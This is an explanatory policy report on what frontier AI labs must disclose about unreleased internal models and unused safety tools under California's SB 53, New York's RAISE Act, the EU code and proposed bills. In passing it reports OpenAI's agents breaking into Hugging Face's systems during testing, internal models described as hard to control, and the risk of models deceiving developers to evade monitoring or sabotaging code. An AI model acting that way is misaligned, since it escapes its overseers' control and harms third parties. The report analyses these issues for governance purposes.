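# What AI labs should have to disclose about unreleased capabilities and unused safety tools

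## What AI labs hold back, and from whom

The labs that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, know things about those models that outsiders do not. A lab may have an unreleased model that can do things none of its public models can, or a safety method that it built and tested but does not use. Governments have begun to require labs to report some facts about their models. People who study the field disagree about whether labs should have to disclose unreleased capabilities and unused safety methods, to whom, and how soon.

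### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model for its own work, whether or not outsiders can use the same model. Some researchers use the term only for models that are unavailable outside the lab. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject that narrower meaning because it excludes models that do sensitive work inside the lab but are also on sale. They define sensitive work as AI research, engineering training runs, producing training data, testing other models and maintaining the lab's computing infrastructure. For instance, OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding agent Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

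Labs use a model internally for weeks or months before release, partly to find out what it can do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes the usual sequence as safety testing, evaluation and further refinement inside the company, followed by a possible public release. Labs also benefit from using the model from the first day. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, increased its staff's productivity by an average factor of four. Release takes work that internal use does not. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists some of this work, including classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud companies, legal and press work, and extra training in skills such as slide design that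 a lab's own researchers hardly need.

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case because Anthropic published a system card for it, the document in which a lab describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Early signs in training worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems. The review went well, and staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model and published the card six weeks later, on 7 April. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes it as a 244-page card for a model the company did not intend to release to the public. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners,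 for defensive work. The company noted that its safety policy had not required this restriction. It also admitted that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluations, which had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do and of relying too heavily on monitoring the model's written reasoning.

Safety tests timed to public release don't address the harm a model could do in the weeks before it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, made this point early on in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Carmakers crash-test cars and toymakers check for choking hazards before sale, which makes sense because the main danger is to the customer. But an AI model can do harm before it has any customers, because thieves may steal it or an insider may misuse it. Charnock and colleagues add that a model that pursues its own goals, or that someone has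 tampered with, could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt its successors' training data.

### How far ahead the internal models are

The evidence on the size of the gap consists of testimony and, for one lab, a chart.

Most of the testimony comes from *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a 24 November report for the news site Axios. Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who described unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything the two companies had released and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees had stopped believing that anyone could release these models safely. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that new safety requirements could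 slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back even if doing so hurts the company. As Mills reports them, neither reply disputes that the unreleased models are far more powerful than the released ones.

Anonymous, worried sources can't establish how capable the unreleased models are, and "far more powerful" is vague. But some of what these models can do is public. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. Mills also attributes the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models.

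In *If it's not safe for the public*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Brinton estimated how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones. The estimate is based on a chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, from which Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The chart shows scores for public and internal models, with each internal model placed at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it. Brinton compared the two groups day by day from late February to late September 2026 and found that the internal models led by about 5 points on average, or 5.4 points after allowing for a period when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable, its strongest public model.

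The points are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, built by the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score for general ability, much as an IQ test does. The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150, so 5 points is a quarter of the gap between them. When the index launched, 5 points also corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes about half the time. If that still held, and the best public model could handle tasks that take a skilled person a day, the internal one could handle tasks that take two days.

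A lead in points can also be expressed as time. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's scores, the company's models gained 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 points a year from then on. A 5-point lead is about nine weeks of progress at the newer rate, compared with nearly four months at the older one. A six-week delay in release now leaves the public about 3.3 points behind, up from about 1.8. Patel also expects delays to grow, because releasing a model slows a lab that is racing to build the next one.

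Brinton's figure still needs a wide margin of error. Anthropic calculates its version of the index partly from internal tests, so its scores do not exactly match Epoch AI's. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) noted that two internal models on the same chart were only 1.6 to 1.7 points from public models of the same date, or about three weeks of progress, and warned that some of the apparent pattern may be noise. The average may also be too low. The chart leaves out any time when a smaller team had a model before most employees did, and a general index can hide a larger lead in one field. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on cybersecurity tests. That result is for the version partners received in April, which was much stronger than an early internal one, so a single name can cover models of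 different ability. The chart gives no information about OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

A lead of about two months would be unremarkable in most industries, but it matters more in AI because the product helps build its own replacement. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* raises a broader worry that a large gap makes AI more likely to advance faster than society can understand and react to it.

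### Why a safety tool goes unused

A safety technique is any method for lowering a risk from a model. Examples include training methods, monitors of the model's behavior, filters on requests and answers, detectors of AI-made text, and tests. Labs leave some of these unused for different reasons, and an outsider who sees only that a tool is missing cannot tell why.

Many safety tools fail because a monitor misses what it should catch, or a training method makes the model worse at everything else. Nobody loses protection when a lab drops a tool like that, although another lab may spend months on the same idea if it never learns the result. Other tools are never finished because the researcher who started the work leaves or the team moves on to the next model. That may reflect badly on the lab's priorities, but the lab has no finished tool to withhold.

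Other tools work, but labs hold them back because they are expensive or would put off users. A monitor that reads everything a model does uses computing power, and a filter strict enough to stop most dangerous requests will turn away some harmless ones. Customers may also dislike a tool, a concern that comes up in discussions of the text watermark that OpenAI built and then held back. Outsiders should worry most about tools withheld for these reasons, because the lab saves money or keeps users while other people carry the risk.

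Labs also cite security. Someone who knew exactly how a filter recognises a request for help with a weapon could word the request to get past it. This is a good reason to keep the filter's workings secret, but not to leave it switched off, because a lab can use a filter without revealing how it works.

A shelved safety tool is one that a lab has built and tested but neither deployed nor published. This definition excludes unfinished work and secret safeguards that are already running. It includes failed tools, although withholding those deprives outsiders of a research result rather than a protection. Whether a tool counts as failed depends on the standard the lab sets. A detector that catches nine fakes in ten is useless for some purposes and well worth using for others, and a lab that dropped it because of its cost could sincerely say it was not good enough. Without the test results, the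 lab's stated reason is of little use to outsiders.

A lab can also use a technique in one place and not in another. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, told Fortune that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Even for models that outsiders can use, the safeguards may depend on the version. Anthropic released a single model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. During training there can also be a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. Outsiders therefore learn rather little from a lab's claim that its model has a certain safeguard unless the lab also says which version and which users it applies to.

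### What to tell, to whom, when and in how much detail

Any disclosure rule has to specify what the lab must disclose, to whom, when, and in how much detail. A rule can be strict on one of these and lax on another. For example, a rule could require a lab to report every internal model, but only in a one-paragraph yearly letter, which would reveal almost nothing.

Charnock and colleagues propose four headings for disclosures about internal models: what the models can do, how the lab uses them, what safety measures apply and who is in charge of them. Their safety examples cover measures already in place and how hard the lab has tried to break them. These disclosures would omit a tool that the lab never switched on, so unused tools need a separate heading.

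When outsiders learn about a model depends on what triggers the duty to report. If the trigger is public release, they hear about a model like Mythos Preview six weeks after the lab starts using it, and they never hear about a model that stays inside the lab. Maheshwari and colleagues would have a lab write a risk report whenever it puts a substantially more capable or riskier model to internal use. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting test scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Reports can also differ in detail. A lab might say only that it uses a model for coding, or it might give the share of changes to its training code that a human expert reviews. The second disclosure is far more useful for judging risk, but it also tells competitors more.

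The possible recipients include the public, government bodies and outside evaluators. Information released to the public also reaches attackers, and nobody can take it back. A government body can keep a secret and, if the law allows, act on what it learns. Maheshwari and colleagues would give most information about threats from a lab's own staff only to regulators. An outside evaluator is an independent body that a lab allows to examine its models or internal records, usually in confidence. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of a report that the public could read only with redactions. An evaluator sees more than the public does but cannot order a lab to change anything.

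Rival labs are usually the recipients a lab most wants to exclude. Charnock and colleagues worry that news of a lab shifting its computing power towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own research. But everyone except the lab that paid for a safety technique has an interest in sharing it with rivals, because only a rival could use a good monitor on another frontier model. Unreleased capabilities and shelved safety tools may well need to be disclosed to different audiences.

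Disclosure also differs from release, because a lab can tell people that something exists and what it does without letting them use it. In April 2026, anyone could read at length about Mythos Preview, even though almost nobody could use it. A lab could likewise publish how well a detector performs without releasing the detector.

One position is that labs should decide for themselves what to publish. Another is that they should have to send detailed reports in confidence to regulators and outside evaluators. A third is that they should have to make the evidence itself public, with only narrow exceptions. The most far-reaching proposals would also require labs to release the research or the models. Brinton would let labs use only publicly released models for their own research and development, and Patel would make them wait until a model has been public for at least 90 days before using it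 to build the next one.

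## What the law already makes labs disclose

California passed the first American law on what frontier AI labs must disclose. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. The European Union has its own rules, and the US federal government relies on a voluntary arrangement that it has refused to explain publicly.

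### Who SB 53 covers, and for which risks

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. That total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, according to the full text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The definition doesn't depend on release, so the law also covers unreleased models. The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all well above that threshold.

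Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

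SB 53 therefore makes labs report on dangers rather than on capabilities. If an internal model makes a lab's researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic estimated for Mythos Preview, the lab need not report the speed-up unless it concludes that the speed-up raises the chance of one of the listed disasters. This is a large omission, because the ability to speed up AI research is a main reason to worry about a gap between internal and public models.

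### The two documents that labs must publish

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, several of which concern models still inside the company. The developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively for its own work, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

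Labs largely decide what to write under each topic. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, and that developers need only explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, so a cautious company has a reason to promise little and keep the wording general.

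The other public document is a transparency report, due by the time a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It gives basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under the framework. Developers can meet the requirement with a system card that contains all this information.

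Under SB 53, a lab deploys a model when it lets an outside party use the model, change it, copy it or combine it with other programs. Sharing it with outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count. Anthropic probably deployed Mythos Preview when it gave the model to a few partners, even though the public could not use it, so a transparency report would have been due by 7 April. No public report was due when staff began using the model on 24 February. A lab that keeps a model entirely to itself never has to publish a transparency report on it.

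SB 53 lets labs redact both documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Labs must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They don't have to send that text to anyone, and the law doesn't assign any official to check whether a redaction was necessary.

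A frontier developer can often legally decline to discuss what an internal model can do, but SB 53 forbids it to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could not, for example, tell the public that a model poses no catastrophic risk while its own tests showed otherwise.

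### What the state learns in confidence

SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The summary is due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. This is the only routine duty in the law that can apply to a model before anyone outside the company uses it.

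SB 53's summary requirement is weak. The lab writes both the assessment and the summary, and it can propose its own timetable. The law sets no minimum content for the summary, so a lab need not list the models its staff are using. Because the duty covers "any assessment", a lab that has not yet assessed a model has nothing to send, although its framework must explain how it assesses internal use.

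Three months is also a long time at the current pace. Brinton estimates that Anthropic's internal models were about nine weeks of progress ahead of its public ones. A lab could start using a model internally the day after it sent one summary and start selling it before the next was due. The state would then learn about the risks of internal use after customers had the model.

Few people will read these internal-use summaries. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The office and the state's Attorney General may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not cover the summaries. The annual report that the office must produce from 2027 will cover only incidents, in anonymous and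 aggregated form. SB 53 therefore gives state legislators no clear way to find out whether labs are using dangerous models internally.

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

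Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

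The first three kinds apply only if someone has already been harmed or a disaster has already happened. If thieves copied the weights of a lab's best internal model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not count under the first kind. (SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a broader definition that includes property damage.) Only the fourth kind covers near misses, and only if the lab judges that catastrophic risk has gone up.

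In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, apparently without injuring anyone. Lawyers could reasonably differ on whether the agents also deceived OpenAI in the sense of the fourth heading, and on whether the test was "designed to elicit" what they did. In *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, a summary of a bill to strengthen SB 53, the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan (2026) called it unclear whether any incident of the past year, including this one, met the threshold. It added that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from the companies' voluntary reports. Bauer-Kahan is promoting the bill, but the text of SB 53 supports the complaint.

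### Who checks

Under SB 53, a large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this class and trivial for the biggest. Only the Attorney General can sue. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

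*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing SB 53, defends the law's basic design. Policymakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by producing evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The guide leaves much for California to settle, including how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also concludes that the state will need to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents and to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

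So far the law relies much more on trusting labs than on verifying what they disclose. The Office of Emergency Services receives documents and reviews incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to enter a lab, test a model or demand the full assessment behind a summary. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can investigate suspected violations. His office is monitoring compliance with SB 53 and has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to White's (2026) report for the privacy association IAPP, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. An investigation is most likely to start after something has visibly gone wrong, but the risks of an internal model may not be visible from outside the lab.

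### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher than California's SB 53. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the version the legislature passed because it would have required reasonable safeguards and stopped companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

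Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the condition that legislators would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought the act into line with SB 53. Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so labs do not yet have to comply.

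New York's amended act covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. According to IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance, the threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as California's. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. When Governor Hochul's office announced the law in December 2025, it said developers must report incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. It also put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

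New York will also have an office dedicated to its law, which California lacks. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, the office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, and will have power to enforce some provisions against large developers. Bank supervisors are used to reading confidential documents that companies are reluctant to share, so this office may learn more from a vague summary than an emergency agency would, though it has no record yet.

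Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, groups the three laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the New York and Illinois laws as frameworks inspired by California's SB 53. The states have mostly repeated one approach, so the gaps in California's law are likely to recur in the other two.

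### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed.

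Under the code, a lab sends a "Model Report" to the Commission's AI Office by the time it puts a model on the European market. Measure 7.1 covers what the report must say about the model itself. The lab must describe what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and how it differs from the lab's other models on the market. It must also describe how people have used the model so far, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The report must list the versions on the market or in use, and how they differ in their risks and in the measures against those risks.

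These requirements are more specific than California's. A lab that used a version without safeguards internally and sold a version with them would have to explain the difference, which bears directly on the case of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The report would also reveal that the lab had used the model for AI research. But the AI Office gets the report only when the lab is ready to sell the model, after any period of internal use, and the lab may not have to report on a model it never sells. The AI Act separately requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations of training. That notice can come before release, but it gives the Commission little information about what the model can do.

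Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents in which a model was directly or indirectly involved. A lab has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches include the theft of model weights, and they count even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face attack would fit the cybersecurity category far more easily than any of California's four categories. However, Mills attributes the attack to unreleased models, and the AI Act's focus on models in the European market leaves room for dispute over whether such an attack is covered.

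The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's limit for a single violation.

### The federal government's early access

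No federal statute requires labs to disclose unreleased capabilities to the federal government the way SB 53 requires them to give California summaries. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could access leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

Later events made the arrangement look less voluntary. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. Brinton had to allow for this withdrawal when estimating Anthropic's internal lead. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis treats the result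 as a licensing system in practice.

A lab that has seen the government withdraw a rival's models has a strong reason to cooperate, so federal officials may well learn more about unreleased models than any state does. But federal access is also timed to release. If the framework had existed in early 2026, a 30-day window before Mythos Preview was announced would have opened on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model. If a lab intended to keep a model for itself, there would be no release date from which to set the window.

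The public learns even less. The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not disclose details of the framework, so outsiders can't tell what labs hand over, what officials test or what happens when a test goes badly. If a lab's access agreement contains confidentiality terms, those terms might also override some of its obligations under California's SB 53, which gives way where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer.

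### What lawmakers have proposed

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal law to go further than SB 53. In a 2025 critique, it argues that agencies should be able to start a formal process for setting standards and then enforce them. The standards could draw on best practices that emerge from the industry's own commitments, including minimum safety measures. This would help when several labs already use a safety tool and one does not, but it would help less when a single lab has tested a tool and told nobody, since an unknown method can't become a recognised best practice.

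California is closer to acting. On 18 November 2026 the state published its Government Operations Agency's recommendations, developed with outside experts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main ones. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards. Independent testers would assess models at every stage of training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident, and the state could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. The recommendations also include transparency about automated AI research, the subject on which SB 53 is weakest.

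Two bills followed on 7 December. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. The state would assign "embedded evaluators" to large developers, which the bill defines as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. These evaluators would be independent overseers who work with the company on a continuing basis. The bill would also expand the definition of a reportable incident to cover the losses of control of summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident to the government, or one hour to alert an authority if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could also issue emergency orders, including orders to disclose information relevant to an incident.

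Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB*, a commentary on both bills, that AB 1 would treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a separate catastrophic risk and would lower the size threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the current one. If so, the first change would require labs to include a model's contribution to AI research in their risk assessments. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill and expects legislators to fix technical problems in it.

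The second bill, State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, has the more ambitious aim of slowing AI development. According to White, frontier developers would publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide computing power between safety research and advancing the technology, and independent evaluators would verify them. This fixed schedule is unusual, and it means a lab could not delay disclosure by delaying a release. Mowshowitz lists further provisions, including minimum spending on safety and security, limits on the share of computing power that goes to AI research, and a delay before a lab may use a new model for that research.

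Bonta is sponsoring both bills. Mowshowitz notes support from several AI lab employees, though one OpenAI employee who liked AB 1 had doubts about SB 27's computing limits. Neither bill is law. The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, and Newsom's successor as governor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign whatever passes.

### Safety tools that a lab built and did not use

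SB 53 does not require labs to disclose a shelved safety tool. Suppose a lab builds a monitor that catches most attempts by a model to sabotage the company's code, finds that it slows every task by a fifth, and decides not to switch it on. The lab's framework would describe the measures the lab applies. Its transparency report would summarise the risks and the steps it had taken, and its quarterly summary would cover any assessment of the danger from internal use. All three documents could be complete and accurate without mentioning the monitor.

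Two provisions come close to requiring disclosure. If the lab's framework had named the monitor as one of its protections, removing it could be a material change, which the lab would have to justify publicly within 30 days. But no rule forces a lab to name particular tools, and a framework is unlikely to include one that never went into use. The ban on misleading statements might also apply if a lab claimed that no good method existed for controlling a catastrophic risk while it had an unused one, but a lab can avoid this by making no claim.

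The other rules have the same gap. The amended RAISE Act follows California's design, and AEI's description of the Illinois law includes no separate heading for safety research. Under the EU code, a lab describes the mitigations it has implemented, and the code's comparison of versions would reveal an unused tool only if the lab had used it on one version but not another. Some jurisdictions require companies to mark AI-generated content, which can lead labs to use one type of tool, but these laws don't require labs to report what else they have built.

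The California bills would make unused safety tools more likely to come to light, but would not create a duty to disclose them. An embedded evaluator under AB 1 might hear about an abandoned monitor from the engineers who built it, and after an incident the state might order a lab to disclose a tool that could have prevented it. SB 27 would show how much computing power a lab gives to safety research, but a lab could report a generous share every month and use nothing the research produced. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke in support of SB 27 at its launch, argued that basic safety practices exist but companies largely don't follow them because they are afraid of falling behind. If he is right, existing rules give the public no systematic way to find out which practices companies are neglecting.

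| Rule | What the lab discloses | Recipient | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, framework | How it manages catastrophic risk, including from internal use | Public, with redactions | Standing duty; 30 days after a material change |
| SB 53, transparency report | Basic facts; for large developers, summaries of risk assessments and results | Public, with redactions | Deployment to a third party |
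| SB 53, internal-use summary | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| SB 53, incident report | Critical safety incidents | California Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority if life is in danger | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if life is in danger |
| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Safety framework; critical safety incidents | Public for the framework; New York State for incidents | Standing duty; 72 hours for incidents |
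| EU code, Measure 7.1 | Capabilities, past and expected uses, differences between versions | EU AI Office | Placing a model on the EU market |
| EU code, Measure 9.3 | Serious incidents | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Federal framework (voluntary) | Access to the model | US government | Up to 30 days before release |
| AB 1 (proposed) | A wider range of incidents | Government authorities | 24 hours; one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
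| SB 27 (proposed) | Models, and the division of computing power between safety and other research | Public, after independent verification | Every month |

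## The case for letting labs decide what to publish

Existing law lets labs decide most of what outsiders learn about unreleased models and unused safety tools. Some companies and investors want to keep it that way and think parts of the law go too far, though not all of them oppose every rule. In *AI Model Facts*, a post for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault proposes that developers publish a short fact sheet with each new model and that anything beyond it be voluntary.

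### Investment, theft and rules that go out of date

Labs spend heavily on work that nobody outside has seen, and they compete on it. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, makes this argument most fully in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which seeks to block a California law, AB 2013, that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. xAI argues that companies won't put time and money into new products if they can't protect the methods behind them, and that even modest facts help competitors. For example, it says a rival who knows the size of xAI's datasets can work out what its own are missing. Customers judge a model by how well it performs and have little use for such details, so xAI expects the law to help its rivals more than anyone else.

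The argument applies at least as well to unreleased capabilities. Finding out that something can be done is often the expensive part of research, so a lab that announces a new ability in an internal model saves its rivals some of that expense. The argument is weaker for shelved safety tools, because a monitor the lab never used attracts no customers, although its test results might reveal something about how the lab's models work.

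Publication could also help thieves and foreign competitors. A report on an unreleased model shows which model is worth stealing, and too much detail about how the lab guards it could show a thief where to start. A report doesn't directly help with distillation, though, because training on a stronger model's outputs requires access to that model.

Technology also changes faster than legislators can rewrite reporting rules. SB 53 had been in force for little more than six months when the Hugging Face attack raised doubts about its definition of an incident. But any legislature that writes looser rules so that they will last can expect complaints that they are too vague. xAI already argues that AB 2013 is unconstitutionally vague because it doesn't specify how much detail a developer must give.

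### The burden on small firms

Perault worries mainly about start-ups, which Andreessen Horowitz calls "Little Tech". Laws that punish inaccurate or incomplete reports are expensive to obey because a company has to make sure its reports contain no errors. A start-up may have no lawyers to do this work, unlike a large platform that may have thousands, and each state with its own rules adds more of it. Perault expects the burden to leave fewer and larger companies in the market over time.

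The proposed fact sheet would list a model's training data cutoff, release date and supported languages, the company's headquarters location, links to the terms of service and perhaps scores on well-established tests. Only developers of base models would have to publish one, not start-ups that adapt someone else's model. Companies could then compete to disclose more. Perault cites Anthropic, which chose to publish a Responsible Scaling Policy describing its safety and security practices.

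The small-firm argument is a good one against a broad law. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no company-size threshold in AB 2013. But the argument is weak against duties on the labs with the most capable unreleased models. SB 53 already limits its heavier duties to large developers, and AB 1 would do the same with its embedded evaluators. The fact sheet would add very little to the basic facts SB 53 already requires, and it would not cover models that stay inside the lab.

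### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right of people and companies to choose what not to say. How much protection companies get depends on which test a court applies. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains the most lenient test, which comes from the Supreme Court case *Zauderer*. It generally lets a government make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, as long as the requirement isn't unduly burdensome. Intermediate scrutiny, a common test for commercial speech, requires a substantial public interest and a rule that directly advances it without going much further than necessary. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, and governments usually fail it.

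Perault argues that many proposed AI duties would be unconstitutional, and cites two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that social media companies report on how they moderate content. In both cases, the court objected that the state was making companies give opinions rather than facts. Perault thinks a law requiring labs to speculate about future dangers from their models would also make them give opinions.

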